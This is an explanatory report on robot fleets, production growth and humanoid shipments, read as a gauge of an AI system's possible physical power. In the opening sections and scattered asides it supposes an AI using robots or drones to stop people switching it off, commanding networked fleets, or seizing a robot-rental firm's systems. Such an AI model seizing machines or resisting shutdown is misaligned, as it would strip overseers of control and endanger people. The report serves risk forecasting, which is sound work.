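# Robot numbers, robot production and robot dexterity as measures of AI's physical power

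## What counts as physical power for an AI system

A robot is a machine that moves about or handles objects with some independence from a human operator. Industry bodies have counted robots since at least the 1990s, mainly to follow the market. People who study the risks of advanced AI use the same figures as a rough measure of how much an AI system could do in the physical world without human help.

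AI systems now do much of the work that people do at desks, including programming and analysis, while most building, nursing, farming and repair still needs human hands. Roboticists know this pattern as Moravec's paradox, in which tasks that people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Some people find this reassuring, because an AI system that turned against people, or that served a small group who did, might outthink everyone and still lack the robots to guard a building or mend a power line. Robot numbers, production and dexterity are of interest because they bear on whether people would keep this physical advantage, and for how long.

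What counts as physical power depends partly on what the AI would need bodies for. It might need them for force, to stop people from switching it off or to make them obey, or for upkeep, the labour that keeps power stations, mines and chip factories running. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems and machines that could handle all of that upkeep without human labour. Force and upkeep call for different machines. A small armed drone, for example, can kill a person but cannot change a fuse. An AI might therefore gain the means of force well before the means of upkeep, though if it used force at that stage it would be attacking the workforce that kept it running. It might also get things done through people it paid or persuaded, which robot counts don't capture.

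### The kinds of machine

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, bases the terms in its yearly robot counts on the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) (Müller 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). ISO defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". Because of the autonomy requirement, it classes a mechanical arm that a person steers from a distance (teleoperation) as a "robotic device", not a robot.

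An industrial robot is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator that moves along at least three axes and is used in industry. It is usually an arm on a fixed base. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes a typical one, an arm from the Japanese maker FANUC that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times.

Service robots perform useful tasks for people or equipment. Some work in factories, such as the wheeled carriers that move parts around a plant. The Federation counts these as service robots because they usually have no arm. The service-robot volume of *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025) divides service robots by who can run them. Anyone can use a consumer robot, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, but a professional robot, such as a wheeled carrier that moves goods around a warehouse, needs a trained operator, who is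 responsible for the robot but need not steer it.

A humanoid robot, such as Tesla's Optimus, has a human-like torso, arms and head. Some counts include humanoids on wheels and others don't. Quadrupeds are four-legged robots used mostly for inspection and security rounds. The Chinese firm Unitree is the largest maker of them, and entry-level models now cost about $1,600. A drone is an uncrewed aircraft. FPV (first-person-view) drones, which have changed the war in Ukraine, are small drones that a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera.

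Adding the International Federation of Robotics' industrial and service robot figures doesn't give an accurate total. When a manufacturer mounts an arm on a wheeled platform, the Federation counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot, so the sum counts some machines twice. The Federation also generally leaves out drones, and it excludes all military machines because it promotes the peaceful use of robots.

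### Fleets, output and doubling time

A second source of confusion is the difference between a stock and a flow. The operational stock, or fleet, is the number of robots in use on a given date. Output, shipments and installations are flows, meaning the numbers of robots made, sent to buyers, or put to work in a year. These flows can also differ from one another, because a robot that leaves the factory in December may spend months in transit, in a storeroom, or with the engineering firm that builds it into a production line. Müller allows suppliers to report shipments where they cannot report installations, and notes that the two can differ for such reasons.

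One rule connects flow to stock:

fleet next year = fleet this year + output − retirements

Suppose factories make 10 million robots a year and each one lasts five years. The fleet grows by 10 million a year until it reaches 50 million after the fifth year. From the sixth year on, 10 million robots wear out each year as 10 million new ones arrive, so the fleet stays at 50 million. In general, if output is constant, the fleet settles at annual output multiplied by working life in years.

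The rule applies directly to the robots in factories today. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) puts the world's fleet of industrial robots at 5 million, after more than 600,000 installations in 2025. Müller estimates most of that fleet by adding up the last 12 years of installations, assuming that every robot works for exactly 12 years. If installations stayed at their 2025 level, the fleet would still grow until it levelled off at about 7.2 million. But the 12-year working life is a guess, and a study from 2000 suggested that it might be nearer 15 years, which would raise that limit to 9 million. Müller expects the newer low-cost robots to last less than five years, and a working life that short would lower the limit to below 3 million.

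For weapons, annual production can be much larger than the number in existence, because a weapon such as an attack drone may fly only once. If a country made 2 million attack drones a year and each survived for a month on average, it would have about 170,000 at any one time.

Output is seldom constant, and the usual way to describe its growth is the doubling time, the period that a quantity takes to double at its current rate. For a quantity that grows by a fraction g each year,

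doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 9% a year gives a doubling time of about eight years; growth of 100% gives one year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that output doubles every 98 months for robotic arms, every 33 months for drones, every 10 months for quadrupeds and every 6 months for humanoids.

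How long robot production takes to reach a given level depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from the roughly 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière estimate for 2025 to 10 million a year requires a little over nine doublings. That would take under five years at the humanoids' recent pace of one doubling every six months, nearly eight at the quadrupeds' pace, and about 25 at the drones'. Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month figure as a guide to future growth, because it starts from a tiny base and because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

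Durability also matters much less in a young, fast-growing industry than in a mature one. If output is steady, making robots last ten years instead of five eventually doubles the fleet. If output doubles every year, the same improvement adds only about 3%, because most of the fleet is less than a year or so old.

### Five conditions

A robot in the statistics is not yet a robot that an AI could use. Before a machine adds to an AI's power it has to meet five conditions:

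1. It works. It has left the storeroom and is in running order.
2. It can do the task that the AI needs done, in the place where the task arises.
3. It runs without a human operator.
4. The AI can command it, and the people nearby cannot simply take the controls back.
5. Something can keep it powered and repaired.

If half of a fleet met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one machine in 32 would meet them all. They are not really independent, since a machine that runs by itself is more likely to have a network connection, but the calculation shows how quickly a large count can shrink. The table applies the conditions to four common machines.

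| Machine | Works | Can do the task | No operator | AI can command it | Power and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | Yes | Its own weld | Yes | If its controller is on a network | Mains power; technicians |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Floors only | Yes | Often, through an internet connection | Charges itself; owner does the rest |
| Piloted FPV drone | Yes, perhaps for one flight | Force, yes; upkeep, hardly | No | Not while a pilot flies it | Crew changes batteries |
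| Warehouse robot | Yes | Carries, rarely grips | Yes | Yes, through the site's software | Charges itself; technicians |

The welding arm is strong and precise but has a narrow range of uses. Its program covers one job in a controlled setting, and other equipment or people must bring the parts to exactly the right place. "Reprogrammable" means somebody can change its motions without altering the hardware. If an AI could write new programs well, the same arm would become useful for more jobs, though it would still be fixed in place.

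Robot vacuum cleaners show why raw totals mislead. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made close to 50 million robots of all kinds in 2025, and that about 99% of them were drones or wheeled robots, the latter mostly vacuum cleaners. A vacuum cleaner easily meets several of the conditions, but it has no hand, and a software update can't add one.

The FPV drone is the reverse case, because its body can already do something that matters for force but it still needs a human pilot. How hard it is to replace that pilot depends on the surroundings. In *IERA Award 2026 Goes to Flying Warehouse Robots by Verity from Switzerland* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics describes indoor drones that navigate warehouse aisles and scan barcodes without human intervention or satellite navigation. A warehouse has no wind and no enemy jamming the signal, so this is weak evidence about a battlefield.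 It does show that drones need pilots because of limits in software and sensors more than limits in the aircraft.

Of the four, the warehouse carrier is the closest to something an AI could use immediately, because a computer already controls where it goes. It can move things but usually cannot pick them up.

Better software would fix some of these shortfalls but not others. Denain and Rivière point out that developers can copy software almost instantly, while every robot needs parts and a factory. So the useful part of an existing fleet could grow suddenly, without any new machines, if an AI learned to pilot drones or to program robot arms for unfamiliar jobs. Better software can also partly make up for crude hardware. Denain and Rivière cite the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. The means of commanding machines are spreading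 too, for ordinary commercial reasons. In *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, the International Federation of Robotics describes factories connecting their data systems to the systems that control physical equipment.

Repair looks like the hardest of the five. Fixing a robot is skilled manual work, in awkward places, on faults nobody planned for. An AI could do without human mechanics only if it had robots good enough to be mechanics, and those robots would need repair too.

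### The human workforce as a yardstick

The obvious comparison for the size of a robot fleet is the number of people at work. UN News (2026) reports an International Labour Organization (ILO) projection of 4.9% unemployment for 2026, or about 186 million people. That implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom about 3.6 billion are in work. The 5 million industrial robots come to roughly one for every 720 people in work.

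Comparing the number of robots with the number of workers is crude. The 3.6 billion workers include accountants and teachers as well as bricklayers. A robot that could do a person's job at a person's speed might also work 8,000 hours a year, against about 2,000 for a full-time employee, and so do the work of about four people. At that rate, the 50 million robots in the example above would supply the hours of 200 million workers, between 5% and 6% of the total. Most of today's robots can do a much narrower range of work than a person, and many are slower than people at anything outside their one job.

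An AI also wouldn't have to match the whole human workforce. Much of the world's labour goes into feeding, housing, teaching and entertaining people, and an AI that cared only about its own upkeep could do without most of it. Nobody knows how much labour it would still need. The 3.6 billion figure is best read as an upper limit, probably well above the actual need.

### What each kind of evidence can show

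Counts bear mainly on the first condition, and their quality varies. Müller collects data on industrial robots from nearly all suppliers in the world. The data on service robots are much weaker. Müller and Jurkat's team had data from 294 of the 944 producers they knew of, and 51 of those had sold nothing yet. They present the totals as a minimum and strongly discourage readers from combining successive editions into a trend.

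Tests of robot hands and software help show whether a machine can do a task. They can measure success rates and speed exactly, but only for the objects and rooms in the test. Epoch AI grades robot abilities on a scale that runs from skills shown in the laboratory under severe limits, to reliable laboratory performance, to limited pilots, to full commercial use with proven economic value. A good test result reaches the second grade at most.

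Assessing how much physical power robots give an AI system also requires operating records, such as hours run, breakdowns, and how often a person had to step in. These records are the only direct evidence of how much the robots depend on human operators and repair. They are scarce and tend to come from companies that sell robots.

A forecast that extends the current trend shows where robot output would go if nothing changed, which is seldom what people want to know. Denain and Rivière therefore also look at past production surges, such as those of tanks and fighter planes in the Second World War. These cases can show that a given growth rate is physically possible, but not which robot part would run out first, which requires going through the parts list.

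Models of robots building more robots depart further from observed data. They calculate what would happen if machines supplied the labour for their own production, and the results are only as reliable as the assumed build times and costs. Denain and Rivière mostly set the effect aside, arguing that it would start to matter only after people had deployed a great many capable robots.

Expert judgement fills gaps in the other evidence, sometimes where it is easy to miss. Müller's forecasts of industrial robot sales draw in part on the opinions of leading manufacturers and large users. In May 2026 the International Federation of Robotics predicted that humanoids would not see mass adoption as general factory helpers, or in private homes, in the near or medium term. The Federation's members know factory floors better than most forecasters do, but many of them also make the conventional arms that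 humanoids might one day replace.

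## Counts of industrial and service robots

Industrial robots have the best statistics of any robots, and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) published new figures for them in September 2026. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that there were 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and that annual installations rose by 11%. Popa (2026) reports in *China installs 59% of new factory robots as EU installations fall 11%* that installations reached a record 603,000, up from 254,000 in 2015.

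Chinese factories took 354,000 of these robots, or 59%. The United States overtook Japan for second place, far behind China. The table's 2025 country figures are IFR's, two of them taken from *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. The 2024 figures are from The Robot Report's *IFR* (2025), a trade-press summary of IFR's previous edition.

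| Country | Installed 2024 | Installed 2025 | Change | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 295,000 | 354,000 | +20% | 59% |
| United States | 34,200 | 38,500 | +12% | 6% |
| Japan | 44,500 | 36,200 | −19% | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,600 | 30,200 | −1% | 5% |
| Germany | 27,000 | 24,800 | −8% | 4% |
| India | 9,100 | 10,500 | +15% | 2% |
| All others | 102,000 | 109,000 | +7% | 18% |
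| World | 542,000 | 603,000 | +11% | 100% |

Nearly all the growth came from China, which installed 59,000 more robots than in 2024 while the world total rose by 61,000. The rest of the world installed a little under 250,000 robots in each year.

China's share of the existing fleet is smaller, at between 43% and 47% at the end of 2025. Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume*, a Romanian report that relays Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), puts the world stock at about 5.08 million and the European Union's at 712,000, or 14%. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) gives China about 2 million at the end of 2024, some 4.5 times as many as Japan. The estimate of China's share adds its 2025 installations to that stock. The low end assumes that all the robots retired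 worldwide that year were in China, and the high end assumes that none were.

Most new robots also go to a few industries. In China, electronics makers installed 96,400 robots in 2025, car makers 78,900, and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, together 72% of the Chinese total. Demand in other industries can change sharply. Popa reports that Chinese food and drink companies installed 37% fewer robots in 2025 after installing 86% more in 2024, and that textile installations fell by 92%. In the United States, car makers accounted for 13,500 of about 38,000 installations, according to preliminary figures in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

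Yeni Şafak reports that 59% of the new robots went into handling and machine tending and 16% into welding and soldering. Handling robots assist some other process, for example by loading a press, taking a plastic part out of a mould or stacking boxes on a pallet. The remaining quarter includes robots for assembly, painting, gluing, cutting and work in semiconductor cleanrooms.

### How IFR arrives at five million

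Müller and his team at IFR get their data from robot suppliers and national robot associations. Most of the major suppliers report their installations directly, and IFR's constitution requires member companies to do so. The team uses the associations' totals to check the suppliers' numbers and to fill in for companies that don't report.

IFR's counts cover nearly all suppliers, with some gaps. The Chinese association can legally share only its members' data, so IFR could be missing some small makers in the largest market. Dealers may also re-export robots without the makers' knowledge, so that IFR counts them in the wrong country. IFR excludes "dedicated" robots, which a larger machine controls, as well as loaders built for machine tools, machines that place components on circuit boards, and automated storage systems. A modern electronics plant therefore has much more automation than its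 robot count suggests.

For the stock, IFR relies on its 12-year sum of installations, because Müller considers it unfeasible, for the foreseeable future, to observe the robots actually in use. Japan is the exception, because the Japanese association works out its own national figure. The number of robots that left the count in 2025 follows from the published totals:

retirements = stock in 2024 + installations in 2025 − stock in 2025

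4,664,000 + 603,000 − 5,080,000 = 187,000

This figure could be off by several thousand, since the 5.08 million is approximate. Under the 12-year rule, the robots that dropped out in 2025 are those installed in 2013, when factories were buying less than a third as many as they do now. They amount to 4% of the 2024 fleet, but because installations have grown so much, this doesn't mean that robots last 25 years. A figure of 187,000 for 2013 is reasonably consistent with the 254,000 that IFR recorded for 2015, so the published totals look consistent with the rule. This checks only the bookkeeping, not how many robots were actually scrapped, and some of the 187,000 are probably still working.

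If robots last 15 years, as the industry's study from 2000 suggested, those installed in 2011, 2012 and 2013 would still be running. Unless more robots were installed in 2011 or 2012 than in 2013, these would add at most 560,000 to the total, for a fleet of about 5.6 million.

Tax depreciation periods are much shorter than 12 years. Germany's standard period for a robot is five years in the car industry and six in mechanical engineering, and American tax law also uses five. Müller thinks these periods understate real working lives, because owners can refurbish a robot. If every robot lasted only five years, the fleet would consist of those installed from 2021 to 2025, between 2.7 and 2.8 million. That is an extreme case today, but it will become less extreme if the low-cost arms that Müller expects to wear out within five years take a growing share of sales. The 12-year rule would then overstate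 the fleet by more each year.

### Growth and forecasts

At 9% a year, the fleet doubles in just over eight years. IFR's president, Jane Heffner, describes the 5 million as "more than double the number seven years ago", which would require average growth of more than 10.4% a year. Both figures can be right if growth was faster earlier in the period, in which case it has slowed a little.

Installations have risen at the same long-run rate, from 254,000 in 2015 to 603,000 in 2025, or 9% a year. This is in line with Denain and Rivière's estimate for robotic arms. Growth was uneven, however. The 542,000 installations of 2024 were 2% below the 2022 peak, and the number then jumped in 2025.

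IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7% a year after 2026. If growth is steady, factories would install 2.9 million robots over the four years. Under the 12-year rule, the robots installed from 2014 to 2017, close to a million at the least, would leave the count over the same period. The fleet could therefore reach about 7 million by the end of 2029, or roughly one robot for every 510 people in work, compared with one for every 720 or so now. Factories installed more than 500,000 robots in 2021, and when those leave the count in 2033, the industry will have to install as many again to keep the fleet from shrinking.

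On 25 September 2025, IFR forecast 575,000 installations for the year, growth of 6%. The outcome was 603,000, growth of 11%. The forecast was only 5% too low, but nearly three-quarters of the year had already passed when IFR published it.

The forecast errors for individual countries were larger and partly cancelled out. The Robot Report relayed an expectation of low single-digit growth for Japan, but installations there fell by 19%. IFR had seen room for average growth of 10% a year in China until 2028, and the market grew by 20% in the first year. IFR had expected the world total to pass 700,000 by 2028, but its new forecast implies about 750,000 that year.

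One low forecast is not enough to show that IFR usually forecasts too low. If anything, one might worry that it would forecast too high, since it represents robot makers and Heffner is also a vice president at Teradyne Robotics. The new forecast depends heavily on China, where, Popa reports, IFR expects growth of 5% to 10% a year until 2029. IFR is therefore treating China's 20% growth in 2025 as a one-off. If China grew 20% again in 2026 and the rest of the world stayed flat, the increase of about 70,000 robots would take the 2026 total past the forecast.

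### Service robots

For service robots, IFR reports mainly sales, and the data are much patchier. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* puts sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025. Of these, 117,500 (47%) were for transport and logistics. Hospitality robots came second, most of them used to guide visitors, give information or provide a video link, and floor cleaners came third. Full-size humanoids accounted for about 7,000 sales. IFR reports medical robots separately, including 8,400 surgical robots, 57% more than the year before.

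These numbers come from 238 suppliers, and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) does not scale them up to the whole industry. Because the sample changes from year to year, successive editions can contradict each other. IFR registered more than 205,000 sales for 2023. For 2024, its *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) gives just over 199,000, which it reports as a 9% rise. That rise implies a 2023 figure of about 183,000, or 22,000 fewer than IFR had reported a year earlier. Growth from 2023 to 2025 is 22% if calculated from the headline totals, but 35% if calculated by multiplying the two published growth rates together. Sales are clearly rising, but these data are too inconsistent to estimate a doubling time.

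IFR registered sales of about 650,000 machines in total over those three years. The fleet of professional service robots is therefore likely to number at least several hundred thousand, and could be much larger.

Surveys of robot sales may miss robots that companies build for their own use. Amazon, which builds many of its robots itself, announced in mid-2025 that it had put its millionth robot to work. A million robots is a fifth of the number IFR counts in all the world's factories. Most of Amazon's robots carry shelves, carts or parcels around warehouses.

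Renting is another complication, because a company that rents out robots may keep a software connection to all of them, at many customers' sites. An AI that took over the company's systems might then reach machines it would otherwise have to break into one site at a time. Renting is already the main business model for professional service robots in the United States. The worldwide rented fleet is still small, but it grew by 31% in 2024 to more than 24,500 robots.

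Consumer robots outnumber all other robots. People bought almost 34.2 million of them in 2025, 37% more than the year before and nearly seven times the number of industrial robots in use worldwide. Most are built for household chores.

### How much of the fleet an AI could use

Of the five conditions for a useful robot, factory robots best meet the requirement to work without an operator, because IFR counts only machines that do. Under the ISO definition, an industrial robot's controller follows a "task program", which is a stored set of instructions for a specific job, so in that sense all 5 million robots are scripted. Some also use cameras or learned software to adjust their movements, but we can't tell how many from IFR's count because it classifies robots by mechanical type, country, industry and application.

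Probably well over half of robots simply repeat fixed movements, judging roughly by the mix of applications. Three-quarters of new robots handle parts, tend machines or weld, and in much of this work the same part arrives in the same place all day. A more exact estimate is difficult because the handling category also includes robots that use cameras to pick jumbled parts out of a box.

Changing what these robots do is partly a software problem. "Reprogrammable" and "multipurpose" are separate parts of the definition, and Müller explains that a multipurpose robot can take on a different application "with physical alteration". The ISO definition of a manipulator also excludes the end effector, which is the gripper, welding gun or other tool at the end of the arm, so IFR is in effect counting arms without their tools. An AI that wrote excellent robot programs could make a welding arm weld better,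 but for the arm to pack boxes instead, someone would have to change the tool and probably rearrange the conveyors and fixtures around it. Specialist engineering firms called system integrators do much of this work today.

The 12-year rule assumes the first condition, that the machine works. IFR's data do not cover whether an outside system could take control of a robot, or who would repair it.

IFR's service robot figures include some remotely controlled devices, so a person may still be steering some of the robots counted.

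The count is more useful for judging scale. If every industrial robot supplied as many hours as four full-time workers, which is a generous assumption, the fleet would match about 20 million people, or 0.6% of those in work. A welding robot may be faster than a human welder, so it could match more than four workers at that one job. Even so, the fleet would have to be many times larger and far more versatile before its size suggested that an economy could run without people.

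Nearly half of the fleet is in China, so access to Chinese factories would matter more to an AI system or a government than access to those of any other country. The industries that buy the most robots make electronics, cars and machinery. That work is similar to what building more robots would require, but very different from farming, nursing or repairing power lines.

Factories still employ many people per robot. According to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), manufacturers have an average of 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, or one for every 66 people. South Korea has the highest density, at 1,066, followed by Singapore at 873 and Germany at 469. Even South Korean manufacturers employ about nine people for every robot. Some of those people work in offices, and plants could perhaps do without others, but South Korean manufacturing still depends on a large human workforce.

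## Shipments of humanoid robots, 2024 to 2026

A humanoid could in principle do a person's job in a place built for people, without the special tools and fixtures that a factory arm needs. Humanoids are still rare, and the figures for them are much less reliable than those for industrial robots. IFR's figure of 7,000 sales in 2025 includes only full-size machines from the suppliers in its survey. Other figures come from market-research firms, industry bodies and the makers themselves. Caixin Global (2026) notes that the sector has no unified standards.

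### Growth and the main makers

The market-research firm IDC estimated that makers shipped about 18,000 humanoids in 2025, 508% more than the year before, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). That growth rate implies that makers shipped about 3,000 in 2024.

Other estimates for 2025 start at about 13,000, which Robotics and Automation News (2026) attributes to Omdia, another research firm. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives 16,000 installations, close to Denain and Rivière's estimate. CNMRA, a Chinese trade site, reports that China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance counted about 20,000 for Chinese companies alone. Omdia's total is probably too low. Shen (2026), in *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*, reports that Omdia had estimated about 4,200 for the Chinese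 maker Unitree before the company disclosed more than 5,500. Correcting this alone would raise Omdia's total to about 14,300.

Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, dominate the market. AgiBot, founded in Shanghai in 2023, sells full-size and compact two-legged robots and a wheeled series. Unitree, of Hangzhou, also makes four-legged robots, and its humanoid sales are mainly of the G1, a small model popular with universities. UBTECH, of Shenzhen, sells larger Walker S robots, mostly to car and electronics factories.

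American companies are far behind Chinese ones. Omdia estimates that Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics shipped 150 humanoids each in 2025, according to the South China Morning Post. Figure was the only non-Chinese company in IDC's top ten for the first half of 2026, with shipments in the dozens, according to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026), a Turkish report on IDC's figures. Agility, 1X and Boston Dynamics were still concentrating on development.

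The latest count, reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), is Counterpoint's estimate of more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Adding the 16,000 shipped in 2025 gives about 54,000 humanoids, roughly one for every 90 industrial robots in use, or one for every 67,000 people in work. Some of those 54,000 have surely broken down or gone into storage.

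Growth may be slowing. Counterpoint's figures imply about 10,000 shipments in the second half of 2025 and more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, a doubling time of between five and six months. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were only about 42% above the quarterly average for the first half, a doubling time of nearly nine months. One quarter is weak evidence, and sales may be seasonal, but a slowdown would support Denain and Rivière's doubts about the six-month doubling time.

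### State support and prices

Fortune (2026) reports that China's 2026–2030 five-year plan targets humanoid robots, among other technologies, and that Chinese start-ups have massive state support. China now has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). These makers can buy motors, controllers and reducers (precision gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force) cheaply and quickly from domestic suppliers.

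The state is also an important customer. Yeniçağ mentions that the government has set up "robot schools" to train AI systems for physical work, and these need robots to collect data. PureSource News (2026), an unsigned rewrite of another outlet's story, puts Chinese orders in 2025 at more than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), mostly from state-owned enterprises. That would be about two-thirds of IDC's $440 million estimate of worldwide humanoid revenue that year. The source is weak, and orders are not revenue, but the claim fits with other accounts. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that the industry relied at first on demonstration orders and policy-backed pilot projects, and that growth now comes from regular commercial use. If he is wrong about commercial use, demand could fall sharply once the state has enough robots.

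Yeniçağ reports that IDC's average price for a humanoid robot fell from $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to $29,600 in the first half of 2026. But IDC's figures for the whole of 2025 give an average of only about $24,400. Subtracting the first half leaves roughly 13,300 robots sold for about $265 million in the second half, or $20,000 each. Unless IDC has since revised its 2025 figures, the average price rose by nearly half in early 2026. The most likely reason is that larger robots made up a greater share of sales.

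Humanoid robot prices vary widely. John Koetsier, a technology journalist who summarises the IDC data in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), has also covered a $3,555 humanoid that he calls slow and basic. UBTECH earned about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size robots and related services in 2025, or more than $100,000 per robot. An average price therefore gives little idea of what a humanoid able to do factory work would cost.

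### Rival counts for the first half of 2026

At least six organisations have published totals for the first half of 2026, and the highest is more than twice the lowest.

Three estimates come from research firms that also name the leading makers. Smart Analytics Global estimates that 19,100 humanoid robots were shipped (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) puts the total at more than 22,000, and IDC puts it at nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026).

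The other figures are higher. 聯合新聞網's *大陸人形機器人出貨 占全球78%* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites 36,000 robots from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports the Scene Application Alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000. The highest figure comes from Zhang Feng, who heads a national industry group for humanoid robotics. He told the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August that China had shipped more than 40,000, or 97% of the world total (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

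| Who counted | Total, January–June 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 | About 5,800 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | About 11,400 |
| Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 (Chinese makers) | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Frost & Sullivan | 36,000 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
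| Zhang Feng's industry group | Over 40,000 (China) | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Much of the disagreement among the research firms is over the smaller makers, whose shipments are in the last column (each total minus the two leaders). IDC has the highest total of the three but the lowest figure for the two leaders combined, so its extra robots all come from smaller makers. The firms also disagree about individual smaller makers. Counterpoint credits the Beijing company Galbot with more than 1,100 shipments, while IDC gives it about 400. China has more than 140 makers, most of which don't publish accounts, so a firm can reach a much higher total just by finding more of them.

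Wheeled robots explain less of the difference between shipment totals than one might expect. Excluding them would lower every total, but Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint both count them and still differ by 3,000 or more robots. Humanoid Guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs* (2026) lists AgiBot's wheeled series among the machines that Smart Analytics Global counted. Counterpoint counts that series and Galbot, whose range includes wheeled two-armed robots.

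Counts also depend on whether they measure orders, production or deliveries. According to Unitree's listing prospectus, as 廖 reports it, the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of only 5,215, because some customers had not formally accepted their robots by the end of the year. In an earlier statement, in January, Unitree (2026) put its output at more than 6,500 and said that orders were higher than deliveries. The company's figure for 2025 could therefore be anywhere from 5,215 to more than 6,500 depending on the definition. This spread of about 25% is large, but too small to explain the difference between 20,000 and 40,000.

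Zhang's figure is the hardest to accept. According to the research firms, AgiBot and Unitree together shipped between 13,600 and 16,700 humanoids in the half-year. For Zhang's figure to be right, the other Chinese makers would have had to ship more than 23,000, at least twice IDC's count for those makers and about four times Counterpoint's. His six-month total is also higher than Counterpoint's total for nine months. 廖 notes that Zhang's report doesn't explain how it counted shipments. The count might include orders, robots that makers use themselves, or small machines that other counts leave out.

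Frost & Sullivan may well count more small machines, since its revenue estimate of $540 million comes to $15,000 per robot, about half of IDC's average. That estimate is also lower than IDC's total, so Frost & Sullivan probably values sales differently too.

The Alliance's count is lower than that of Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy, even though industry groups want their industry to look large. Makers also choose which count to cite. When AgiBot advertised its market position in October, it cited Counterpoint, whose figure for AgiBot is the highest of the three. That figure is consistent with AgiBot's own production claims. Counterpoint's estimates imply that AgiBot shipped about 19,300 humanoids from the start of 2025 to the end of September 2026, and the company says it had built 20,000 by September. But Counterpoint may have used the company's own numbers, which would make the agreement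 weaker evidence.

An estimate of 19,000 to 25,000 humanoid robots shipped seems the most reasonable for the first half of 2026. The totals from all three research firms that break them down by maker fall within that range, and the range is consistent with what the largest makers have disclosed. The Alliance's total of 30,000 would not be far outside the range if the Alliance has found small makers that the others missed.

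### The quarrel over wheels

AgiBot and Unitree both claimed first place for 2025. AgiBot reported about 5,100 shipments, and Omdia and IDC ranked it first. Unitree replied that it had shipped more than 5,500, counting only "pure" humanoids delivered to end customers and not its two-armed wheeled robots. It suggested not adding different types of robot together for comparison.

El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree has spent months criticising AgiBot for counting wheeled and legged machines together, and has boasted of building 18,000 two-legged robots in total.

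Unitree could lead a count of legged robots, depending on how many of AgiBot's have wheels. On Counterpoint's figures, Unitree would be first if more than about 2,700 (28%) of AgiBot's 9,700 robots were wheeled. On IDC's figures, more than 40% of AgiBot's robots would have to be wheeled. By the third quarter, AgiBot's lead was small, with 28.8% of world shipments against Unitree's 26.1%.

The dispute has more to do with marketing than with what the robots can do, since both companies were preparing to sell shares. Legs matter on stairs and rough ground, but in a factory or warehouse a wheeled machine with two good arms is probably more useful than a small biped that performs on stage. Full-size robots are also a minority. According to CGTN, they made up only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids that IDC credits to AgiBot in 2025.

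### What buyers do with them

Most humanoids so far have gone to entertainers, researchers and the centres that collect training data for robots. El Diario Web gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% |
| Data production and research | 27% |
| Service and guidance | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% |

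Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict Counterpoint. Linda Sui, the founder of Smart Analytics Global, says industrial and commercial applications accounted for more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier (GDN Online, 2026). Counterpoint's figures for manufacturing and logistics come to less than 18%.

The two accounts would differ only in how they label buyers if "commercial" includes everything that a business pays for. Counterpoint's shares for entertainment, service, manufacturing and logistics add up to 70.3%, almost exactly the figure Sui reports. Entertainment would count as commercial because the companies that rent out dancing robots for events are businesses, and AgiBot's compact X2 is popular in China's entertainment rental market.

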